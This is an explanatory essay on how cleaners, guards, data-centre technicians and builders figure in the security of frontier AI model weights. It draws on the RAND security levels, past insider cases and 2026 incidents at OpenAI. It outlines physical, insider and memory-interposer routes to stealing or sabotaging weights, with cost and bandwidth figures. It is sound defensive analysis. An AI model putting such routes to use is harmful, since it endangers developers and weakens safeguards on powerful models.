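# Non-research staff and the security of frontier AI model weights

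## What model weights are, where they sit and who works around them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer, so the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have reason to guard them more closely than almost anything else they own. Few people at these companies need access to the weights to do their jobs. Many others, including cleaners, guards, electricians, data centre technicians, help desk agents, assistants and recruiters, work in the same buildings or support operations remotely. These are support staff, meaning everyone who works for or at an AI company without doing research or building models, whether as employees or through a contractor.

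Security specialists use the word insider for a person with authorised access to a building, system or information who could misuse it, knowingly or not. A night cleaner with a door badge and the chief scientist are both insiders, though they have access to very different things. Support staff also do much of the security work. Guards check badges, cleaners notice a box that wasn't there yesterday, and help desk agents decide whether callers are who they claim to be.

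### The file and its size

A large language model turns a text into numbers, multiplies them by one large table after another, and ends with a probability for every piece of a word that could come next. The entries in the tables are the weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little, over a huge quantity of text, until the model predicts well. When training stops, the company has a file of numbers. Anyone with that file, enough computing power and the architecture, a short description of how the tables fit together, can run the model.

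A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Sending those 16 trillion bits over a network takes about half a year at 1 megabit a second, 44 hours at 100 megabits a second and 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of most of the field's vocabulary, counts this size as a help to the defender, because a company can more easily notice or block a very large copy. The report's stricter benchmarks therefore include a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. That limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, which is one reason the people with access to the building matter.

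### Why a copy is worth stealing

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of AI, puts the cost of developing closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) in the hundreds of millions of dollars. To reproduce the weights without stealing them, a rival needs the chips, the data and the training methods. According to RAND, a thief needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. An expert may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, concludes that a competitor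 could sell the stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can control its use by refusing requests, watching for abuse and closing accounts, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, raises the concern that a thief could strip out the safeguards and spread an unrestricted version at scale.

Just holding a 2-terabyte model in memory takes at least ten AI chips with 200 gigabytes each, so the most likely users of stolen weights are states, companies and well-funded criminals. A stolen copy also loses most of its value once the developer publishes the weights or a rival publishes equally good ones.

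According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counted at least one leak, "and arguably two", of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in January 2024. I don't find the lack of confirmed thefts very reassuring, because victims may not know about a theft or may not disclose it.

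Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

### How weights differ from other secrets

A password is short enough to remember, and a company can change it as soon as anyone suspects a leak, but nobody can change weights once they are stolen. Passwords and encryption keys still matter a great deal because they can give access to the weights. Source code and architecture are far smaller than the weights, and many more employees need them. RAND judged architecture harder to protect than weights for that reason, since an engineer can memorize it.

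Research know-how is even harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few lines of code, and the experts consulted thought such ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The report lists 44 attack routes, six of them specific to know-how, including looking over someone's shoulder at a screen and steering a friendly conversation. A stolen training recipe takes more effort to exploit than a stolen model, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

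This changes what support staff could give away. A cleaner could pick up an idea from a whiteboard or a conversation, but not 2 terabytes of model weights.

### Where the weights sit

Weights are created on a training cluster, a large group of linked AI chips in a data centre. During training, the system saves snapshots of them, called checkpoints, to storage. The finished model then goes to researchers who adjust and study it, to servers for the company's own use, to inference servers that answer customers, and sometimes to a customer's own site. RAND treats these as five separate environments to protect.

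According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, while inference is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and many locations, and uses the same unchanged file for millions of requests. Each additional site has its own technicians, guards and landlord. Encryption protects the weights better in storage and in transit than while a chip is computing with them.

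Some copies end up on staff computers. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force (a non-profit group that includes AI company security staff), said in the talk *Security* that researchers' own hardware and laptops still sometimes held weights, and expected companies to scale this back. RAND's second security level already rules out keeping weights on such devices. RAND also warns about forgotten copies, such as old checkpoints or a researcher's "temporary" duplicate. As companies move weights back into data centres, the office matters less as a place to find the file and more as a place to get at accounts and keys or overhear conversations.

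### The training machines as a target

An attacker who cannot copy a model may still be able to damage it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Sella Nevo, lists theft, malicious modification and sabotage as separate threats. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the task force, covers the same threats under three standard computer security terms: confidentiality (nobody copies the assets), integrity (nobody alters them) and availability (they keep working).

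Damage can be as simple as a loss of power or cooling that halts a training run. Alteration is less obvious and involves tampering with the data, software or hardware so that the model performs worse or has hidden behaviour. Thiergart argues that sabotage will matter more as AI systems take over AI research, because a developer who loses weeks at that point might never catch up. A rival with an equally good model has little reason to steal one, but may still want to slow the competition. This is a forecast about incentives, and no publicly known case supports it.

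Sabotage doesn't require a 44-hour transfer, and some forms don't require a computer account. Electricians and cooling engineers are therefore more relevant to sabotage than to theft. RAND's 2024 report deliberately excludes integrity and availability, so its levels measure only protection against theft.

### What support staff can reach

Jobs differ from company to company, and the table gives the usual pattern rather than measured data.

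| Role | Physical areas | Time unsupervised | Computer accounts | Information overheard or handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office cleaners | Most rooms, including desks and meeting rooms | Often long, in the evening or at night | Usually none | Whiteboards, papers, waste, unlocked screens |
| Guards and receptionists | Entrances, patrol routes, sometimes every floor | Long, especially at night | Badge, camera and visitor systems | Who comes and goes, and when |
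| Electricians and cooling engineers | Plant rooms, ceilings, sometimes server rooms | Varies with the site's escort rules | Sometimes building controls | Floor plans, equipment layouts |
| Data centre technicians | The machines themselves | Varies; long on thinly staffed shifts | Repair and inventory tools, sometimes server management | Hardware layouts, faulty drives and parts |
| Builders | The whole site before it opens | Long during construction | Usually none | Drawings, cable routes |
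| Help desk agents | Often none, since many work remotely | Long, though calls and tickets leave a record | Tools that reset passwords and register devices | Names, devices, personal details of staff |
| Executive assistants | Senior staff offices | Moderate | A manager's email and calendar | Plans, travel, contracts |
| Recruiters | Offices and interview rooms | Moderate | Candidate databases | Team structure, pay, who works on what |
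| Outsourced contractors | Depends on the contract | Long, under another employer's supervision | Accounts in the company's or the supplier's systems | Customer records, support requests |

Hardly any of these jobs combines rooms, time and accounts. Cleaners have access to the rooms without the accounts, while help desk agents have accounts without access to the rooms. Data centre technicians come closest to having both. To steal weights through most of these jobs, an attacker would also need something else, such as an engineer's credentials. RAND's scoring counts an attack step as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when it does not reach them. On that basis, RAND warns that a maintenance or cleaning service can matter even if it has nothing to do with the sensitive system, as long as it has access to a room that holds a relevant device.

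The same benchmarks depend on support staff for defence. RAND's second level calls for guarded data centres, visitor logs and careful disposal of printed paper, and its third adds frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices. Staff do most of this work on night shifts.

### Three ways a worker becomes a route

Some workers act willingly, out of anger or belief, or for money. Cuban recruiters picked Ana Montes for her opposition to US policy in Central America, and she spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. A state can also train someone first and then help them get the job, which RAND calls candidate placement.

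Other workers give in to a bribe or a threat. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors on charges of passing military information to China for money. Threats can also target a worker's family. RAND describes how an adversary may coax someone into a small breach, then threaten to expose it unless the person keeps helping.

The remaining route is through workers who do not know they are helping, or whom an attacker impersonates without their involvement. Intruders used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to reach tens of millions of personnel records at the US Office of Personnel Management. Deception can also overlap with bribery, since a recruiter can lie about who is paying and why. For example, a worker might believe they are being paid to try a new product.

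Each route calls for a different defence. A background check may turn up debts or a false work history, but it won't stop a caller who imitates an honest employee. Workers under threat need someone they can safely tell, and a contractor who expects to lose the job for admitting a mistake has good reason to keep quiet. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to errors and careless habits among people who mean no harm.

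### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND built its framework from published cases and interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom were insider threat specialists. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. RAND then drew up five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class.

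| Attacker class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical examples | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, with less money and more access | SL3 |
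| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Standard operations by leading state agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5 |

Seven of the 38 routes involve unauthorised physical access, from walking up to a machine to military takeover. Five involve human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and job candidates placed by attackers. Three other routes can also involve support staff: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), eavesdropping, and suppliers with access to information. These counts don't measure how often attackers use each route. RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical and human routes. They did agree that insiders were a significant source of risk.

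SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to include them, so it covers a cleaner or technician who steals alone. The same person working for a foreign intelligence service falls under SL4 or SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind.

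The SL5 attacker has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It also has a state's infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks. Thiergart and colleagues kept this definition in the 2026 draft. The $1 billion figure describes capability, and RAND expects even the strongest states to mount only a handful of such operations. The price of a bribe hardly matters to an attacker with that budget, whether the bribe goes to a contractor or a senior engineer. The attacker is restrained by the risk that the person refuses and reports it. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. Its experts disagreed about what SL4 and SL5 protection would take. Some thought the SL3 measures would already secure a company against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an operation of this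 size.

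## Offices: cleaners, guards and repair staff

A person who spends a night alone in an AI company's offices has several hours of physical access to the computers, papers and rooms that researchers and executives use during the day. If the company has moved its weights off staff computers, that person can't simply find the file and leave with it.

### What a night in the building gives

A cleaner on an evening shift has a good reason to be at any desk and sometimes finds a forgotten badge there. A guard has less reason to lean over a desk but often looks after the spare keys. Repair staff tend to come for an hour or two during the day, with someone nearby. But they are allowed to open equipment and replace parts, and most people watching couldn't tell a normal repair from an odd one.

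Office access still leaves a thief far from obtaining a 2-terabyte file of weights. The table lists what cleaners, guards and repair staff can usually reach, and what else would have to go right for a thief to get the weights.

| Within reach | What it could give | What must still go right | What usually gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer on a desk | A login, or control of the machine | The login works without a physical key, and its owner has access to the weights | Hardware login keys, managed devices, screen locks |
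| Screens and whiteboards | Ideas, results, project names | Someone turns a name or a detail into access | Locked screens, wiped boards |
| Paper and waste | Plans, staff lists, sometimes a password | Usually a second step, such as deceiving a colleague | Shredding, clear desks |
| Meeting rooms | Conversations, if a device stays there unnoticed | The speakers mention something that helps with a later step | Room cameras, searches for devices |
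| Forgotten badges and keys | Entry under another person's name | The owner doesn't report the loss, and nobody checks the face | PINs, quick cancellation, alert guards |

Stealing the weights by way of an office takes at least five steps. The intruder needs time alone near something useful, then a working login or control of a computer. That login has to belong to someone with access to the weights, or lead to such a person. The system that stores the weights then has to release the file itself, although most employees only need the model's answers. Finally, the intruder has to get the copy out of the company, over a network or on a drive, before anyone stops it.

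Support staff can give an attacker the first step and sometimes the second. But if a later step fails, the attacker can often try again, because the cleaner or guard will be back at work the next night.

### A bank's security supervisor, 2004

A gang once completed almost all of a similar chain at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, a Japanese bank. According to press reports of the trial, a security supervisor let two computer specialists from Belgium into the building after hours in September 2004. They installed software on staff computers that recorded keystrokes, including employees' user names and passwords. In early October the gang used those logins to try to send about £229 million to accounts abroad. That figure comes from the trial; the first press reports, in 2005, gave £220 million.

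The transfers failed because the thieves filled in one field incorrectly on the form for SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. On this account, the bank's defences had little to do with stopping the theft. In March 2009 a London court jailed the supervisor, both specialists and two other men.

The supervisor could do this without computer skills because he had the authority to bring in visitors at night without being questioned. A cleaner would have had to get the two strangers past the guards, whom the supervisor controlled. Companies often treat guards as part of the building's defences and rely on them to check everyone else, so a dishonest guard can do more damage than a dishonest cleaner. One answer is to send camera footage and door records to someone who does not report to the site's head of security.

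### Where the route to the weights breaks

The Sumitomo thieves needed only a typed password to log in and a few lines of text to order a payment of millions of pounds. An AI company can take away both advantages.

Hardware login keys protect against logins that use details captured by keystroke software. A hardware key is a small device, often one that plugs into a computer, containing a secret number that never leaves it. When someone logs in, the service sends a new random number, the key signs it together with the website's address, and the service checks the signature. Because the random number changes each time, a recording of one login can't be used for another. Keystroke software could still capture a password and perhaps a PIN, but neither works without the key. This protection is weaker if staff leave their keys in their computers overnight. It also doesn't protect a session that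 is already open, since software running on an engineer's unlocked machine has the same access as the engineer.

Managed devices, which are computers that the company's IT department configures and monitors, cover part of that gap. The department can encrypt the disks, allow only approved programs and get an alert when someone tampers with a machine. The company's systems can also refuse logins from any other computer, so a thief can't log in with a stolen password from their own laptop. With these controls, the software at Sumitomo would probably not have run, or would have triggered an alert before the intruders came back.

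The biggest obstacle for an intruder is that the weights aren't on the office network. At a company that follows RAND's advice, an intruder who takes over a researcher's laptop can make requests as that researcher, who may be able to question a model, or even run experiments on it, without being able to download it. The size of the weights is another obstacle. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder could move 360 gigabytes in an eight-hour night shift, less than a fifth of a 2-terabyte model. Software left on a machine could continue after the shift ends, but the company would then have days to notice.

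An office intrusion can still be useful to a state agency with a hacking team, which may need only a login or access to one laptop to complete an operation it otherwise runs from abroad. But the cleaner's part ends early, and the company can watch for the remaining steps from its own systems. A company is vulnerable if it has the right rules but makes many exceptions to them, such as for a senior researcher who still keeps a checkpoint under the desk.

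### Equipment that never touches the network

Login keys and managed devices protect computers, but they don't help against a standalone camera or microphone. Espionage with such devices has notably involved repair staff.

In the best-known story, the CIA reportedly asked Xerox in the 1960s for help in getting copies of the documents that the Soviet embassy in Washington photocopied. A small Xerox team fitted a camera inside the embassy's photocopier, and the machine's repairman changed the film on his regular visits. The story became widely known in 1997, when *Popular Science* published the recollections of Ray Zoppoth, a Xerox engineer who said he had worked on the camera. It rests mostly on memories more than thirty years old, so the outline deserves more trust than the details.

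The operation depended on the embassy letting the repairman return and on its staff copying secret papers on that particular machine. Model weights aren't photocopied, and AI companies do most of their work on screens, so a modern equivalent would yield much less paper. But offices now have more equipment that outsiders service, including video-conferencing systems, wall screens, door readers, and printers that may store what they print. Much of it is missing from the list of managed devices because people don't think of it as computers. A company can keep an inventory of this equipment, wipe storage before a machine leaves the building, and have someone who knows the equipment accompany the repair staff.

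The remaining defences are physical. A camera in a meeting room shows who enters when no meeting is taking place. Searches for hidden devices range from staff comparing a room with a photograph of how it should look to specialists using detection equipment. The frequent searches at RAND's third level matter because a hidden recorder is unlikely to run for longer than the time between two searches.

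### The recorder at OpenAI

A criminal case from autumn 2026 shows how these defences work in an AI company's office, although the accused was not support staff. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at one of OpenAI's San Francisco buildings. He has pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice's arrest announcement, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), describes him as an engineer at the company since July 2025, and Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* places him on the product team.

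According to the complaint, someone installed the recorder on or about 28 September. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. The room was often used to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend meetings there.

The room also had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the company and the FBI investigated the device. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September. OpenAI says it also used its own models to understand the device and trace where it came from. It then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded him going in and checking behind the television. A still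 from that footage in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* is dated 5 October, which some later reports mistook for the day he planted the recorder.

The complaint also alleges that Alfozan asked a productivity tool about building addresses, meeting rooms, and the rooms' capacities and calendars. It alleges that before the arrest he left a bag unattended in a different room, with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside.

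If the allegations are true, the engineer in the OpenAI bugging case needed little that was specific to his job. It took a badge that opened the front door, a room he could enter despite a rule against it, and an internal directory that showed when and where people met. A cleaner would have had the badge and access to the room, and a better excuse for being there. An executive assistant might have had all three. The researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. That is reasonable, but it addresses only part of the problem, because a recorder in a room can collect information without permission on any computer system.

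OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said on 13 October that it had found no sign, at that time, that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since added allegations. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports their claim that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, and AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content. It is unlikely that dozens of recordings were made in the two days before staff found the device in September. If prosecutors are right, information from meetings had been leaking for some time, and there were earlier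 chances to catch it.

Alfozan's intentions for the recordings are in dispute. He is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and have cited his contacts in Saudi Arabia mainly to argue for keeping him in custody. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk on 19 October, after prosecutors cited frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his bond, whatever the amount, which the judge found troubling.

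On 24 November Tse changed course and released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and an order to stay in Northern California. By then the defence was arguing that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the trade-secret theory or that Alfozan was an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The government replied that its investigation was not finished. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan was to put up $500,000, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported. The day after the release, prosecutors asked the court to revoke it, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave 3 December as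 the hearing date. Alfozan's lawyer says he has kept to every condition and won't flee.

The answer to the Saudi question affects office security less than one might expect, because a foreign intelligence service, a competitor and a curious employee acting alone would all need an unwatched room.

### What a conversation gives away

The size of model weights protects them from a night visitor, but recordings of speech are small. At 16 kilobits a second, enough for clear speech, an hour of conversation takes up about 7 megabytes, so 2 terabytes, the size of a large model, could hold about 32 years of continuous talk. A recorder in a meeting room can easily capture everything executives say there about how the company makes its models.

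How much a rival gains from a meeting or whiteboard depends on the ideas in it. In their RAND report on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better methods alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who was a year behind on methods and caught up by theft could get almost three times as much out of the same chips. This is an upper limit, because it would require stealing a whole year's worth of ideas. A single meeting or whiteboard contains only a few, and some of those would already be familiar to the rival or out of date within weeks.

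Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model further on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of a single idea with a large effect. Anyone who had learned the core techniques before publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards far more usable. The researchers say that how easily an idea is lost depends on how small it is, how many people need it for their work, where the company records it, and whether outsiders can infer it from a model's behaviour. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. One training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its inventors' heads, and a thief needs only one of these. A visitor who can see a screen might get the document version without touching a computer.

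Twenty specialists in AI and security contributed to the work around a workshop in May 2025. They rated human intelligence and other routes outside computing as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from hobbyists upwards. The ratings are a small group's judgement of what could work, not of how often anyone tries. They fit the allegations in the OpenAI case, where one person with an ordinary job would have been enough.

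The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people, devices and rooms hold a complete picture. A company that confines its most sensitive discussions to a handful of rooms can reserve cameras, frequent searches and special cleaning arrangements for those rooms and leave the rest of the building under ordinary rules. If it holds those discussions in every open-plan area, it must either watch all its cleaners closely or accept the leak.

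The report's benchmarks for protecting know-how against the strongest states include isolated facilities shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with research more than weight security does, because ideas are present wherever people work. They therefore let a company set the two levels separately. It might protect its weights at the fourth level and its know-how at the second if it considers the weights the likelier target. The company would then knowingly accept the risk that a stranger in a meeting room learns some of that know-how.

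### Guards as protection

Offices also need protection from people who are not trying to steal secrets. At about 5 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with a chair, according to an FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). Stills from the surveillance video show security staff approaching him while he holds kerosene. The staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him at the scene and recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter.

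Prosecutors accuse the man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, less than 90 minutes earlier. Police found a document on him that set out his opposition to AI and listed the names and addresses of apparent company leaders and investors. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody was hurt at either place. He faces state and federal charges.

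Nothing in the affidavit suggests an attempt to reach the company's models. Security staff on a night shift dealt with the attack, and their account of what the suspect said is part of the FBI's evidence. Login keys and network rules had no bearing on the attack. Guards at a frontier AI company now have to expect violence as well as theft, and their employer, often an outside contractor, should reflect this in their training and pay.

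The security jobs at OpenAI and Sumitomo were much the same. Both companies relied at night on people they probably knew far less well than their engineers. Close supervision would have helped at Sumitomo's London office, where one man could vouch for his own visitors, but supervision alone doesn't make staff want to raise the alarm. Staff also need to know whom to tell, for example when a cleaner notices something new behind a television.

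## Data centres: technicians, builders and leased sites

Data centre technicians work every day on machines that hold model weights on their drives and in memory, whereas an intruder in an AI company's office still has to find a way to reach the weights from a desk. The AI company usually knows less about these technicians than about its office cleaners, because most of the technicians work for other companies.

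### Who touches the machines

Construction crews pour the floors, run the cables and fit the doors and cameras. A large site needs several thousand of these workers, often hired through several layers of subcontractors. Once the site is built, electricians look after the transformers, the backup batteries and the switchgear that routes power, and cooling engineers maintain the pumps, chillers and pipes. Neither group often needs to open a server, but the equipment they service is also controlled by computers, and suppliers often connect to it remotely.

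In 2013 thieves entered the network of the US retailer Target with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and took about 40 million payment card numbers. The contractor had the account for billing and project paperwork, and Target's mistake was to let such an account lead towards its payment systems.

Technicians in AI data centres often replace failed drives, memory modules, chips and cables. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,000 chips, nearly eight a day, most of them caused by hardware. It is therefore normal to see someone with a trolley opening a server at any hour. A disposal firm collects the equipment at the end of its life.

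### Renting from someone else

Few AI companies own all the data centres they use. At OpenAI's first Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle rents them and runs the machines, and OpenAI uses the computing power. A technician there can be three contracts removed from OpenAI, whose model is on the machines.

| Arrangement | Who owns the servers | Who does the hands-on work | What the AI company can check |
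|---|---|---|---|
| Its own data centre | The AI company | Its own staff and the contractors it picks | Nearly everything, including who is on shift |
| Rented space in a shared building | Usually the AI company | Its own or hired technicians on the servers; the landlord's guards, electricians and cooling engineers on everything else | Its own locked area, with its own cameras and door records |
| Rented computing from a cloud provider | The provider | The provider's staff and subcontractors | Audit reports, contract terms and electronic evidence from the machines |

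Tenants mostly rely on contracts and audits. An outside auditor visits the operator, checks a sample of records and reports whether the operator followed its own rules, such as cancelling the badges of people who left. A tenant with a large enough contract can also negotiate its own inspections, a say over subcontractors and prompt notice of incidents.

The tenant generally can't see the results of technicians' background checks, which belong to the employer and which privacy law often protects. It may not know the technicians' names. Audits cover a past period, so they are unlikely to reveal a recent bribe. A frontier AI company is a large customer and can demand more than most, but few operators have enough power and chips, which limits its leverage.

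### What builders can leave behind

A builder can hide surveillance equipment in a building, as the United States learned from its new embassy office building in Moscow. Soviet crews began construction in 1979 and cast many of the concrete parts away from the site, where Americans could not watch them. In 1985 the US government stopped the work because its inspectors had found listening devices built into the structure, which could not be removed without taking the building apart. It stood unfinished for years while Congress and successive administrations argued over whether to demolish it. American workers with security clearances eventually replaced the top two floors with four new ones made from American materials, where the embassy kept its sensitive work. The building opened in 2000.

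The embassy was an extreme case, because its builders answered to the government that most wanted to bug it. An AI company that builds in Texas can choose its contractors, and it mainly needs to protect a file, which a microphone in a column can't copy. The comparison fits better where a company builds abroad with a partner close to the host government, as OpenAI has done in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42. It also fits anything a crew seals up before the tenant arrives, such as cable ducts, door controllers and power equipment.

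Building work is easiest to inspect while it is under way. Inspectors can easily look into an open cable duct, but they need a drill once someone has closed the wall. If parts arrive finished, inspectors also need access to the workshop that made them. For the same reason, US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets control the construction itself.

### Stored weights and the people who destroy drives

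Once the machines are running, the easiest thing to carry away is a drive. Companies encrypt stored weights so that a technician who steals a drive can't read them without the key, which is kept on a separate device, usually a tamper-resistant one in another place. A server has to identify itself before it receives the key, and it keeps the key only in working memory, which is erased when the power goes off.

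Encryption does not protect the data on a drive if the key leaves with it, for instance when someone removes a whole server that holds both. It also fails if nobody switched it on. The US bank Morgan Stanley paid a $35 million penalty in 2022 after hiring a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to retire thousands of drives and servers. Some turned up on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, some of the equipment could encrypt its contents, but the bank had left that feature off for years.

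Nothing in the Morgan Stanley case suggests that anyone wanted the data, but Roy Lynn Oakley knew what he had. He was a labourer for Bechtel Jacobs, the contractor cleaning up a former uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and his work included breaking up equipment whose design is still secret. Prosecutors said he kept pieces he was supposed to destroy and looked for a foreign buyer. In January 2007 he handed them to an undercover FBI agent posing as a foreign government's representative, expecting $200,000 in return. The government charged him that July. In 2009 he pleaded guilty and received a six-year prison sentence.

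Oakley had no part in designing anything, and the plant had closed two decades earlier. But the scrap still contained the secret, and labourers on a cleanup contract handled it. The Oak Ridge plant could not encrypt metal, but an AI company can encrypt its drives, so a disposal worker gains nothing by keeping one. As a second safeguard, the company can record each drive's serial number, have two people watch its destruction on site, and check the list of destroyed drives against the original record. These checks also protect honest disposal workers from suspicion when a drive goes missing for some other reason.

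### Weights on the move

Weights also move from storage to chips, between chips and sometimes between cities, and cable contractors work on all of those routes. Encryption protects the weights fairly well in transit. The draft SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It also calls for armoured and alarmed conduit around cables that leave a protected area, even though the data is already encrypted.

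Traffic inside the data centre is much heavier, because a large model runs on many chips that continuously exchange results. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protected mode on NVIDIA's current Blackwell chips encrypts the connections between the main processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips in one system. A large training run also sends data between racks over an ordinary network, and the company has to encrypt that traffic separately.

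### Weights in use

Weights are harder to protect while in use. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model runs. Confidential computing is designed to make that place as small as possible, using processor features that keep data encrypted in memory and prove which software is running. Intel sells it as SGX and TDX, AMD sells it as SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA offers a version for AI chips.

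In a rented data centre it works roughly like this:

1. The server starts a protected virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the landlord's own software never holds.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. The AI chip produces a signed report of its own. This step is called attestation.
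3. The AI company, from its own premises, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If they match, the company sends the key that unlocks the weights.

Weights in the AI chip's memory still aren't encrypted. *CloakLM* explains that encrypting that memory would slow down every calculation, so the chip stores the weights as plain values and relies on access rules to block unauthorised programs. Outsiders also have trouble checking how well these rules work. NVIDIA's system is proprietary and very complex, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to piece together how it works in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They reported security findings to the company.

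Confidential computing changes which support staff a tenant has to trust. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, the tenant doesn't have to trust the landlord's system administrators or technicians who handle machines that are switched off. The tenant must still trust whoever hosts the running machine not to carry out invasive physical attacks. In most clouds the same company hosts and administers the machine, so the tenant still relies on that company's technicians even though it treats the company's software as untrusted.

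### Attacks on the memory

Researchers published three attacks in the autumn of 2025 that tested this trust. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board between a server's memory module and its slot. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which tampered with memory traffic on servers using the older DDR4 memory. The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, which only observed such traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000.

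*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then did the same to servers with newer DDR5 memory, whose speed might have ruled out cheap equipment. They used second-hand equipment and spent under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000.

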